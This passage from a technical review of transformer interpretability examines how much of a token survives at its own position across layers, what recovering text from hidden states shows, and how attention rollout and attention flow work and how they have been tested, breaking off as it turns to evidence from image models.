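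By the middle layers, then, a head that attends to the position of "astern" is probably attending to the whole word "northeastern". Adding up the scores of a word's tokens would largely fix the ranking in this case. The evidence comes only from Llama models and English text, though.

The hidden state at a full stop can represent the entire sentence before it. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct the preceding text word for word from that hidden state alone, at five layers in each of seven language models. The decoders were always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of three to five nouns, and typically right more than 50% of the time for sentences with more complex grammar. The vocabulary was small (80 occupations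 and 16 verbs in the simple sentences), so this was much easier than reconstructing arbitrary text.

Such a test can't show whether the model itself uses the information at the full stop. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) investigated this by swapping hidden states. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and Google's Gemma to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then replaced the hidden state at the full stop after a fact such as "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", and asked "Is Ben purple?" In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the transplanted fact about 60% of the time after a swap in layer 4, and about 20% in other layers. The effect in GPT-2 also peaked in layer 4, while Gemma's answers hardly changed.

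Chauhan and colleagues also set hidden states to zero. In layers 7 to 11 of GPT-2, accuracy stayed high even when they kept only the hidden states of full stops and question marks. Much of this is due to the question mark, which comes last in the prompt, so it is a natural place for a left-to-right model to gather its answer. In Gemma, punctuation was never both necessary and sufficient in the same layer. Attention to a full stop should therefore be credited to the preceding sentence in some models and layers but not in others.

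Removing tokens from the input doesn't show whether a high score reflects the token itself or information the model stored at its position. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did worse on two benchmarks without articles, commas and other minor tokens, even when the removed tokens were irrelevant. Deleting a punctuation mark also deletes whatever the model would have stored at its position, so a removal test can seem to confirm a full stop's high summed score even when the content that mattered came from other tokens.

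### Replies in defence of the sum

The residual connection offers some support for summed attention because it copies each hidden state into the next layer, so a position keeps part of its earlier content. Abnar and Zuidema agree that this plays a significant role in tying the same position together across layers. The three-token example leaves out the residual connection, and including it can change the ranking. If the old state supplies half of each new one, B contributes the most to C's final state (0.41), followed by C (0.36) and A (0.24), which is the same order as in the plain average. A leads only if the residual connection supplies less than about 31% of each new state.

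How well this reply works therefore depends on how much of each new state is carried over from the previous one. Abnar and Zuidema use the equal split as a simplification. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares this assumption with direct measurements of mixing and preservation in 32 masked language models.

Even when each layer keeps most of the old state, the share of the input vector that remains shrinks with depth. If each of 12 layers kept 90% of the old state, the residual connection alone would carry 28% of the input vector to the top. The connection therefore links position 5 in layer 10 closely to position 5 in layer 9, but much less closely to token 5.

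Errors in single weights cancel out over 144 heads only if they point in different directions, and many don't. Attention to CLS, to masked positions and to full stops that store a sentence's content always favours the symbol over the words that supplied the content. The errors also tend to grow with depth, as mixing accumulates.

Abnar and Zuidema studied a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They averaged the heads in each layer and compared CLS's attention to each token with the effect of blanking that token out. The rank correlation was 0.69 in layer 1, where every position still holds only its own token. In the next five layers it was 0.10, −0.11, −0.09, 0.20 and 0.29, with wide variation between sentences. These figures suggest that an average over all six layers, which they didn't test, would combine one informative layer with five that add little.

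Mixing can't fully explain such low correlations. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, on the sentiment of film reviews. The correlation between attention and input gradients was only 0.12 in layer 1, even though every attention weight in that layer falls on an unmixed token. Premises 2 and 3 are more likely to be at fault in that case.

The errors matter less when scoring whole passages, as Wang and colleagues do. Brunner and colleagues found that the context in BERT's hidden states comes mostly from nearby tokens, so much of the misplaced credit probably stays within the passage.

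Finally, one could drop the claim about words and argue only that summed attention measures how much a model reads from a position, whatever that position contains. The evidence supports this for single heads in BERT. Pascual and colleagues used gradients to measure how much each head's output depends on the hidden states it reads from. For 90% of heads, this measure's correlation with the attention weights was above 0.85. When they measured dependence on the original input tokens instead, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median in the last four layers was below 0.25. Meister and colleagues likewise found that attention tracks the importance of hidden states notably better than that of input tokens.

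This defence works, but it changes the conclusion from one about words to one about positions. Knowing that a model often attends to position 5 helps to decide which positions to keep in memory, but it doesn't show which words led to a decision. A heatmap that prints the scores over the words can lead readers to infer that it does. The total for a position is also harder to interpret than a single head's weight because, in the 12-layer version of BERT, it sums attention to 12 different hidden states, each with a different mixture of tokens.

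## How much of a token remains at its own position

Measurements of how much of a token BERT keeps at its own position range from 4.5% to 93%, depending on the method. The highest figure comes from testing whether a decoder can recover the token from the hidden state at its position. The lower figures are estimates of how much of that state comes from the token.

### Recovering tokens from BERT's hidden states

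Brunner and colleagues tested token identifiability in the smaller BERT on 408 sentence pairs from a Microsoft collection of paraphrases, with an average of 58 tokens per pair. For each layer $l$, they trained a map $g_l$ to reproduce $x_i$, the input vector at position $i$, from the hidden state $h_i^l$ at the same position. They compared the result with the input vectors of all the tokens in that sentence pair. A token counts as identified if its own input vector is the closest match.

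After the last layer, a linear map identified 93% of the tokens in sentences that it hadn't seen in training. Guessing would identify 1.7%. Even without a map, most hidden states stayed closest to their own input vectors up to about layer 4, and that share then fell steadily. Two other collections of sentences gave similar results.

The test is easier than it sounds because the map has to pick the right token from only about 58 candidates, not from BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also encode position, so a map could find the right candidate from position alone. Brunner and colleagues point to earlier evidence that BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3. Tokens remain identifiable far beyond that layer, so position is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it may contribute.

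BERT's training could also inflate the figure for the last layer. In this test no token was masked, so the original token that BERT had learned to predict was the input token itself. Voita and colleagues found that in their own masked model, information about unmasked input tokens fell through the lower layers and then rose again in the top two. They suggest that the model recovers this information from the surrounding words. In "the key to the cabinets", the final state at position 2 might point to "key" partly because "key" fits the context. (Their estimate relies on sorting hidden states into clusters, so the rise could also mean that the token had become more prominent in the state.)

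Another result from Brunner and colleagues suggests that BERT does preserve the token's identity through its layers. A map trained only on layer 12 identified 94% of tokens there and did even better on most earlier layers. If the top layers had rebuilt the tokens from context in a new form, that map should have failed on the lower layers. A map trained on layer 1 transferred less well, identifying fewer than 70% of tokens in the last two layers. So the way BERT represents a token changes with depth, but the features that identify it in the last layer are already present in the lowest ones.

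The same hidden states also contain information about nearby tokens. Brunner and colleagues trained maps to recover the tokens up to three places to either side. These maps also worked, though much less well than those for a position's own token, and their accuracy fell with distance and in deeper layers.

### The token's share of its own hidden state

Since a hidden state can contain several recoverable tokens, Brunner and colleagues also measured how much each one contributes. Their method, Hidden Token Attribution, uses gradients. The contribution share of token $i$ in the hidden state at position $j$ after layer $l$ is

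$$c_{i,j}^{l}=\frac{\left\lVert \partial h_j^{l}/\partial x_i\right\rVert}{\sum_{k}\left\lVert \partial h_j^{l}/\partial x_k\right\rVert}.$$

The numerator is the hidden state's sensitivity to token $i$, and the denominator adds up the sensitivities to all tokens. A position's own token has the share $c_{j,j}^l$. On the same 408 sentence pairs, Brunner and colleagues found:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
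|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of the position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

If all 58 tokens contributed equally, each would have a share of 1.7%. In the typical final state, the position's own token has about six times that share, but nearly 90% of the state's response is to other tokens.

If a head in a late layer gives the position of "key" a weight of 0.5, and the token "key" makes up 11% of the state there, the token's credit through that position is about 0.05. Summed attention gives the token the full 0.5.

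More distant tokens gain influence in the later layers. In one sentence pair, about a pie business that doesn't fit a company's growth strategy, the state at "fit" draws mostly on the words around it in the lower layers. In the upper layers it also draws on "strategy", the object of the verb, and on the matching word in the second sentence.

These shares depend on the gradient measure. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues object in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that gradients leave out the input vector. Two tokens can have the same gradient while one has a much longer vector and so adds more to the hidden state. A share of 10.7% therefore measures sensitivity, and the token's content could make up more or less of the state than that.

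### Why a token can be both recoverable and a small part

The figures of 93% and 10.7% seem to conflict, but a lookup needs only a direction that stands out. Suppose that the 58 input vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. (In 768 dimensions, unrelated vectors are usually close to this.) Let the hidden state be a weighted sum with a weight of 0.107 on its own token and 0.0157 on each of the other 57. Its cosine similarity is then

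$$\frac{0.107}{\sqrt{0.107^2+57\times0.0157^2}}\approx0.67$$

with its own token, and about 0.10 with each of the others. The lookup picks the right token easily, although the others have 89% of the weight, because their contributions point in 57 different directions.

A linear map can recover a position's own token even when that token doesn't have the largest share. The residual connection carries the token forward unchanged, while attention passes every other token through a head's value and output matrices, which change its direction. The map can learn to amplify the directions in which a position's own token arrives and suppress the rest. This seems to happen often in BERT. In the last layer, the map misses 7% of tokens, but 30% are not the largest contributors to their positions. It must therefore recover the right token at no fewer than 23% of positions even though another token contributes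 more.

Brunner and colleagues conclude that some "identity information" passes through the layers despite the mixing, but leave open how the model preserves it. Their 93% result supports labelling a position with its word, but not attributing all of the position's importance to that word.

### Mixing within a single layer

Kobayashi and colleagues come to what looks like the opposite conclusion, that BERT mixes tokens less than people had thought. They measure mixing within a layer by the lengths of the vectors that the layer adds together. The state at position $i$ after the attention step, the residual connection and layer normalisation splits exactly into a part $o_i$ from the position's own previous state, a part $c_i$ from all other positions, and a constant that they leave out. The mixing ratio is

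$$r_i=\frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert+\lVert o_i\rVert}.$$

The part $o_i$ includes both the residual connection and any attention that the position pays to itself. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT and RoBERTa, a similar masked model, on 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. They compared their ratio with simpler ways of estimating how much of a state comes from other positions:

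| What the estimate uses | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights, with half of each state assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, attention alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Vector lengths, attention and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths, attention, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

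The residual connection has the largest effect on how much of a token remains at its own position. It carries much longer vectors than attention produces, partly because BERT's value and output matrices tend to shrink what passes through them. Attention rollout assigns the residual connection half of each state, which considerably underestimates its contribution. Normalisation reduces mixing between positions a little further because its learned scaling favours the residual part.

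The ratio varied widely around these averages, from 1.3% to 61.3% for single positions in BERT. Mixing was stronger in early layers than in late ones. In the middle and upper layers, the ratio was 19 to 30% at masked positions, against 15 to 20% overall, as expected where the model has to infer a missing word. Mixing was also stronger for frequent words than for rare ones, which fits the smaller shares that Brunner and colleagues found for determiners and prepositions. This difference between frequent and rare words appeared in the two larger BERT models but vanished or reversed in the smaller ones, so it isn't a general property of masked models.

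An average mixing ratio of 18.8% means that a position keeps about 81% of its previous state at each attention step. Over BERT's 12 layers, the part left from the input vector would be

$$0.812^{12}\approx0.08.$$

RoBERTa's average gives about 0.12.

The multiplication is only a rough illustration, because ratios of vector lengths are not true fractions and don't strictly multiply. If the context added in each layer were at right angles to everything before it, the final state would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.73 with the input vector, despite the share of 8%. Some of the context that a position takes in also comes from its own token, through other positions that took it in earlier. The ratio also leaves out the feed-forward networks, which change every state between attention steps. The 8% is close to Brunner and colleagues' 10.7% largely by coincidence, since the two measures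 disagree strongly after the first layer (81% against 30.6%).

Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, do include the feed-forward networks. They split each of BERT's final hidden states into four vectors that add up to it: the rescaled input vector, the combined output of all the attention steps, the combined output of all the feed-forward steps, and a constant part that comes mainly from learned offsets. The share of each part $t$ in the hidden state $e$ is

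$$\mu(t)=\frac{e\cdot t}{\lVert e\rVert^2},$$

which is large when $t$ is long and points the same way as $e$. The four shares always add up to 1. On 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, the input vector dominated at first but made up only 4.5% of the final state. The feed-forward part was 40% or more in most layers, and attention never averaged above 30%.

The 4.5% counts only what the residual connection delivers directly, so it is not the token's total share. If the feed-forward network at position 2 turns "key" into a more useful representation of the same word, the result is counted in the feed-forward part, which no exact method can divide among the tokens. When Mickus and colleagues approximated each feed-forward step with a linear map, 30 to 60% of the variation remained unexplained.

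Still, these estimates all put the token's own share of BERT's final states at about a tenth or less. They differ most in the early layers, where the gradient measure puts that share below a third after one layer, while the vector lengths suggest a slow decline. The cut-off for limiting summed attention to layers where positions still represent their tokens therefore depends on the measure.

### From the current token to the next

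Left-to-right models need to preserve a token at its own position less than BERT does, because they use the final state there to predict the next token. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) measured where the hidden state changes from representing the current token to predicting the next one. Many of these models use the same table of vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so Lys and colleagues could look up which tokens in the vocabulary best matched the hidden state at any layer, a technique called the logit lens.

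They did this for 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. At each layer, they counted how often the input token and the next token in the text each appeared among the top five matches. The input token appeared more often until about layer 17, after which the next token did.

In the middle layers, many states decode to neither the token at their own position nor the next one. In a passage about the Fourier transform, the state at "intensities" decodes to "intensities" up to layer 6, to "itself" for most of the middle layers, and to "of", the next word, in the last six. The timing varies even between neighbouring words. The state at "chord" decodes to the next word, "into", by layer 18, while the state at "musical" still decodes to "musical" at layer 20.

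Using continuous measures of similarity, Lys and colleagues found the same kind of transition in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, but at different depths. No single layer is therefore a safe cutoff for labeling positions with their input tokens when summing attention, even within one sentence.

The logit lens can miss a token that is still there, because it only detects tokens that the hidden state represents in the same directions as the input and output vectors. A state that decodes to "of" may still hold "intensities" in some other form. But Voita and colleagues found a similar loss in a left-to-right model, and their result doesn't depend on those directions. Together, the two results make it likely that the token becomes less prominent, not just harder for the lens to detect.

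Lys and colleagues consider it a flaw that the input token remains at its own position, since it may interfere with predicting the next token. They trained small 150-million-parameter models that could learn to weaken the residual connection, which raised scores on four text collections by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The models learned to weaken it almost only in the final layer. Every head has already received the hidden states by then, so the change would do little to alter what attention weights refer to.

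### Assembling split words at their last piece

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how the hidden state at a split word's last piece comes to represent the whole word. They took English words that Llama2-7B normally reads as single tokens and split them artificially. They then measured the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state the model computes for the intact word, both taken from the second-to-last layer.

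Some splits stay much closer to the intact word than others. The similarity is 0.91 when "poor" is split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 when "error" is split into "err" and "or". For the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth.

To find the parts of the model responsible, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component from a successful split into a failed one and measured how far the final state moved towards the successful word. They used two kinds of pairs:

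- In pairs such as "po-or" and "err-or", only the earlier piece differs. Copying the attention output at the last piece in the second layer closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component in any layer.
- In pairs such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo", only the last piece differs. Copying the same attention output closed 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output in that layer closed 53%.

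Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece of a split word to the last position, where the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. This effect is much stronger than ordinary mixing between neighbouring words. The attention output closed 51% of the gap for split words, but only 6% in a comparable test with phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

The attention weights barely reflect this assembly. Nearly all of the effect in the second layer came from the value vectors at the earlier piece, and copying the attention pattern from one run to the other changed almost nothing.

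Words with more pieces take longer, and their middle positions also stop representing their own tokens. Busigin and Pinter found that the middle pieces pass information from the first piece to the last, each over a span of two or three layers. When they replaced the states at all the middle positions of five-piece words with those from a failed split, similarity to the intact word fell by up to 21%. A head that attends to a middle piece during those layers also receives some information from the first piece.

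The same division of work between attention and feed-forward networks appeared in all twelve language models tested, which came from eight families. The number of layers it took depended on how the model represents word order. It took one to five layers in models with rotary encodings, which build the distance between two positions into the attention scores, and five to ten in models that add a learned vector for each position number.

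Busigin and Pinter could test only words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words and names, which tokenizers actually split, have no single-token version to compare with. Feucht and colleagues' finding that token information is lost early at the last piece covers these cases and supports the same conclusion.

However, this loss does not reliably show that a model has formed a word. Feucht and colleagues used it to search Wikipedia articles for sequences that a model treats as units. Split words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences they found for Llama-2-7b but only 5% for Llama-3-8b, although some of the rest for Llama-3-8b were plausible units such as "gold medalists".

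### Why recovering a token is too weak a test

In left-to-right models, a powerful enough decoder can always recover the token. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a single hidden state almost surely determines the whole text up to its position, and they built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the text in practice. SIPIT starts from the hidden states at all positions in one layer. The state at position 1 depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps this token and tests candidates for position 2, and so on to the end. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this takes at most $nV$ trials, and gradients help to pick likely candidates first.

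SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the hidden states of the smallest GPT-2 model in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order also worked, but took over an hour. SIPIT still recovered every token from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

Recovering a token from its position is not enough to establish the fixed-identity assumption, even though it is possible at nearly every position in these models. The theorem also covers untrained models with random weights. SIPIT needs only a detectable difference between the states that two candidate tokens produce, and a token with a share of 0.1% can produce one, just as a token with a share of 90% can. The test would therefore give the same result for a model that hardly mixes its tokens and for one that mixes them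 almost completely.

How much text one can recover also depends on the decoder. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover a text efficiently from a single hidden state. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a study of GPT-2, also says the difficulty lies in computing the text, since the theorem guarantees only that there is one correct answer. *Rep2Text* (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct Wikipedia passages from the state at the last position in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. On a measure of word overlap where 1 is a perfect match, they scored about 0.60 for passages of 8 tokens and 0.36 for passages of 64. The decoders recovered the general topic much better than the exact words.

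An attention head is far simpler than any of these decoders. It applies one linear map to the normalised hidden state and produces a short vector, 64 numbers long in BERT. The linear test used by Brunner and colleagues is therefore closer than SIPIT to what the next layer can use. But they trained their map to identify the token, and the model's own heads may extract other information.

To find out whether a model uses the information a decoder can recover, one has to remove that information. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models multiple-choice questions spelled out as single characters. They checked whether the original words appeared among the top five matches for the hidden states at the characters. Then, from a chosen layer upwards, they subtracted the component of those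 states that pointed towards each word and measured the effect on the answers.

Removing the reassembled words from the early layers onward sharply reduced accuracy, so the models relied on them. Starting the removal in later layers hardly changed accuracy, even where the words were just as recoverable. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, but removing those greatly reduced accuracy. Most of the words became recoverable only in later layers, when the model no longer relied on them.

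Recovery rates also poorly predicted how well a model handled the spelled-out text. On one set of school science questions, Yang and colleagues recovered at most 54% of the words from Qwen2.5-7B and 70% from Llama-3.2-3B. Spelling out the questions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 2 points and Llama's by 36.

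## Attention rollout and attention flow

If a position holds a mixture of tokens that changes from layer to layer, one remedy is to estimate the mixture at every layer and divide the attention the position receives among the tokens in it. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both need only the model's attention weights and treat the model as a graph, with a node for every position at every layer and an edge from each position to the positions it receives information from in the layer below. They differ in how they combine the weights along these edges.

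### Building the rollout score

The first step is to average the heads in each layer. This leaves one matrix $W^l$ per layer, with a row for each reading position, and each row still sums to 1.

Next comes the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema write a layer's output as the old states plus the states that attention copies, or $V+WV=(W+I)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The rows of $W+I$ add up to 2, so they halve everything:

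$$A^l=0.5\,W^l+0.5\,I .$$

This 0.5 comes from a simplifying assumption rather than a measurement. The assumption is that attention copies hidden states unchanged, without passing them through a head's value and output matrices, so the copied part counts exactly as much as the token's old state.

The third step multiplies the layers from the bottom up:

$$R^l=A^l R^{l-1},\qquad R^0=I .$$

Row $i$ of $R^l$ estimates how much of the hidden state at position $i$ comes from each input token. The last step is to read off the row for the position that produces the output, which is CLS in a BERT classifier. The entries in that row sum to 1, so each one is an input token's estimated share.

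In the three-token example with A, B and C, the adjusted weights are

$$\text{layer 1: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.05&0.3&0.65\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{layer 2, position C: }\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.4&0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the row by the matrix gives A a share of 0.2375, B 0.405 and C 0.3575.

Abnar and Zuidema also compute rollout for a single head by multiplying its attention matrix by the rollout of all the layers below. They still average the heads in those lower layers, because the single head can receive information from any of them.

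### A sum over paths

A's share of 0.2375 is the total of three routes from C's final state down to token A. The route through position A carries 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, the one through B carries 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and the one through C carries 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275. For $L$ layers, the product does the same for every route:

$$R^L_{ik}=\sum_{j_1,\dots,j_{L-1}}A^L_{i\,j_{L-1}}\cdots A^2_{j_2 j_1}A^1_{j_1 k}.$$

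Even a short text has a very large number of routes. Matrix multiplication combines all the routes that have reached the same position into one number at each layer, so it doesn't have to list them. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, the number of operations needed to compute one row grows only as $d\,n^2$.

The contribution of the path through only the residual connections halves at every layer, so after 12 layers it carries 0.02% of the input vector. Each row of $R^l$ is a weighted average of the rows of $R^{l-1}$, so the rows can only become more alike with depth. In a deep model with broad attention, the rollout for CLS may end up close to the rollout for any other position, regardless of what CLS attended to in the upper layers.

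### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same graph and adjusted weights, but treats each weight as the capacity of its edge. A token's score is the maximum flow from the output position to that token, given that no edge can carry more than its capacity and that the flow into each intermediate node must equal the flow out.

A route can carry only as much as the edge with the smallest capacity. For token A, the routes through A, B and C carry 0.05, 0.4 and 0.05, which gives a flow of 0.50. Token B gets 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.70, and C gets 0.55. These scores add up to 1.75, so they are not shares. The sum can exceed 1 because each token's flow is calculated separately and can use capacity already used for another token.

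With two layers, the routes to a token share no edges, so their capacities add up. In deeper models the routes overlap, and finding the best way to divide the flow takes a maximum-flow algorithm. Abnar and Zuidema give its running time as on the order of $d^2n^4$, the square of rollout's. For $d = 12$ layers and $n = 1{,}000$ tokens, $d\,n^2$ is 12 million and $d^2n^4$ is 144 trillion. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the graph by skipping or merging layers, or by treating neighbouring tokens as one.

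Rollout estimates how much of a token's information reaches the output position, whereas flow gives the maximum that could reach it. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow spreads its scores more evenly over a set of important tokens, probably in part because each token's flow score is limited in two ways. The score cannot exceed 1, since the weights leaving the output position add up to 1. It also cannot exceed the total capacity of the edges into the token in layer 1, which is 0.5 plus half the attention the token receives there from all positions.

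In a deep model with broad attention, these two limits may be the only ones that matter. Flow would then give the top score to every token whose summed attention in layer 1 is at least average, and rank the rest by that sum.

### Does flow divide the credit fairly?

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) claimed that flow has a theoretical advantage over raw attention and rollout. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A player's value is the average increase in the payoff when that player joins, over every order in which the players could join. Players with identical effects get identical values, and a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing.

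Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated the tokens as players in a game, with the total flow as the payoff. They argued that each token's flow is its Shapley value because tokens in the same layer aren't connected, so blocking one leaves the flow through the others unchanged.

Metzger and colleagues showed with a counterexample that this step fails. Suppose a position reads from two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, and the layer above reads from that position with a weight of 0.5. Either token alone can fill the upper edge, so whichever is added second adds no flow. Each token therefore has a Shapley value of 0.25, but a single maximum-flow calculation may send all 0.5 through one token and none through the other.

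Their own solution is to run a separate calculation for each token and define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value, but they concede that this is trivial, because any score is a Shapley value if the payoff is defined as the sum of the scores.

In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) keep one calculation for all tokens. They add a penalty term that singles out one solution, because many different flows can be equally large. For a single output position, rollout's shares are one such flow. They also try capacities that include gradients, and report that one such variant beat earlier methods in most of their text classification tests.

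The dispute matters less than it seems, because the payoff is an amount of attention, not the model's prediction. If the flow starts from one output position and can end at any token, the total is always 1, because the attention weights leaving each position add up to 1. In that case, the total can't reflect the model's confidence, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say it does.

### The residual share can decide the winner

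The 0.5 split greatly affects the A, B, C example. The table gives both scores for three assumptions about how much of each new state the residual connection supplies.

| Residual share | Rollout: A | B | C | Flow: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.75** | 0.22 | 0.03 | **1.00** | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2375 | **0.405** | 0.3575 | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.062 | 0.233 | **0.705** | 0.20 | 0.28 | **0.82** |

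Each assumption puts a different token first, and flow and rollout give the same top token in every case. Under rollout, B ranks first only when the residual share is between about 31% and 54%. The conventional split is near the top of that range, so a modest increase in the residual share would put C first.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that other positions in BERT supply about 19% of a new state on average, which is well outside that range. In the last row of the table, other positions supply 14 to 18% of the states at B and C, close to the BERT figure. In the middle row, they supply 35 to 45%.

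For a classifier, the error matters less in practice than the table suggests, because the output position's own token is CLS, which users would normally leave out of a ranking of words. Of the two remaining tokens in the example, B ranks higher than A at any residual share above 31%, and the split affects only the size of its lead. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 everywhere would also be wrong, because the measured share varies widely between positions and layers.

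### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on their verb-number model, a bidirectional model with six layers, eight heads per layer and 96% accuracy. For 2,000 test sentences, they compared each attention score for CLS with the effect of blanking out a token and with the input gradient. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
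|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

In the final layer, tracing attention back to the input raises its correlation with blank-out from 0.29 to about 0.7. This is the result usually cited in favour of rollout, and it shows that the upper layers' attention weights become far more informative once traced.

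On this task, raw attention in layer 1 does about as well as rollout. It scores 0.69 (first column), and nothing needs tracing through earlier layers. Six layers of rollout improve on that score by 0.02 for blank-out and 0.01 for gradients, while flow improves on it by 0.08 for gradients.

Rollout scores low in layer 1 because it adds weight to CLS itself. Its row for CLS is the raw attention row halved, with 0.5 added to CLS's own entry. Halving keeps the other tokens in the same order, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from CLS moving to the top of the ranking. That extra weight falls below 2% by layer 6, so some of rollout's rise from 0.32 to 0.71 comes from this effect fading rather than from better tracing.

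Rollout and flow improved the correlation with gradients much less for DistilBERT on film reviews. In the final layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Each figure is an average over 100 sentences with a standard error of about 0.02, so even this improvement is uncertain.

Abnar and Zuidema also masked a pronoun in each of two sentences and checked whether BERT's attention to the two people mentioned matched its choice between "his" and "her". In "The author talked to Sara about MASK book", both rollout and flow matched BERT's choice. In "Mary convinced John of MASK love", only flow did. These examples illustrate the methods, but two sentences are too few to show which is better.

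A low correlation with gradients doesn't prove that rollout is wrong, because the gradients may be wrong too. Neely and colleagues compared rollout with LIME and four gradient-based methods on DistilBERT, over five datasets. Rollout's average agreement with the other methods was 0.17, on a scale where 1 is an identical ranking. Those methods agreed with one another even less, at 0.11. Neely and colleagues conclude that agreement between methods doesn't show that they are good unless the true ranking is known. The high correlation with gradients in the verb-number model is therefore weak evidence for rollout. The correlation with blank-out is better evidence, because blank-out at least measures what happens when a token in the model's input is blanked out.

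### What rollout still takes for granted

Rollout drops the fixed-identity assumption and the premise that all the credit for an attention weight belongs to the token at the position it falls on. It replaces them with a single assumption, which Neely and colleagues describe as tokens combining linearly through the layers according to attention weights alone. It keeps the two premises about size, that a weight measures how much one position takes from another and that weights from different heads and layers share one scale.

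The assumption leaves out value vectors. In an experiment run for another purpose, Neely and colleagues replaced the attention weights in DistilBERT with uniform ones, so that every position read equally from all the others. The model still classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for the normal version. Rollout would give every word in such a model the same score, even though the model can tell "great" from "dreadful". The words differ only in what the heads copy from them, and rollout doesn't take that into account.

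Rollout also leaves out the feed-forward networks. This creates no false routes between positions, but a feed-forward network can amplify one token's contribution to a hidden state and suppress another's, and rollout keeps the proportions from before that change.

Because rollout averages the heads in each layer, it includes routes that don't exist. Suppose one head in layer 1 writes whether a noun is singular or plural into part of the hidden state, and only one head in layer 2 reads that part. The information travels only through this pair of heads, but rollout spreads it over all the heads in layer 2, including those that attend elsewhere and never read it. Metzger and colleagues found that computing flows for one head at a time gave readable results, because a head often keeps the same task from layer to layer. They warn that this is only a tendency, since every head has access to the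 output of all the heads in earlier layers.

Finally, rollout produces the same map whichever class is being explained, because the attention weights don't depend on that choice. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, it gives one map for both "dog" and "cat". Rollout also gives a positive share to words that counted against the predicted class, just as it does to words that counted for it.

Abnar and Zuidema advised caution because of the simplifications. They suspected that attention flow did slightly better than rollout because it is less strict. If the weights are only rough proportions, following them exactly through six layers gives a result that looks more precise than it is.

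### Evidence from image models

Much of the recent evidence on rollout comes from image models called vision transformers. The main measure is a deletion score. Researchers remove pixels or patches in the order that a method ranks them, plot the probability of the predicted class, and take the area under the curve. A low score is good because it means the probability fell sharply early on.

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) tested explanations of models that detect manufacturing defects. Their main dataset contains maps of silicon wafers that mark each faulty chip, with nine classes of defect pattern. They trained a small vision transformer on it and explained its predictions with rollout. They also trained three other networks, which keep a grid of image features, and explained their predictions with Grad-CAM, which weights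 a late layer's features by their gradients.

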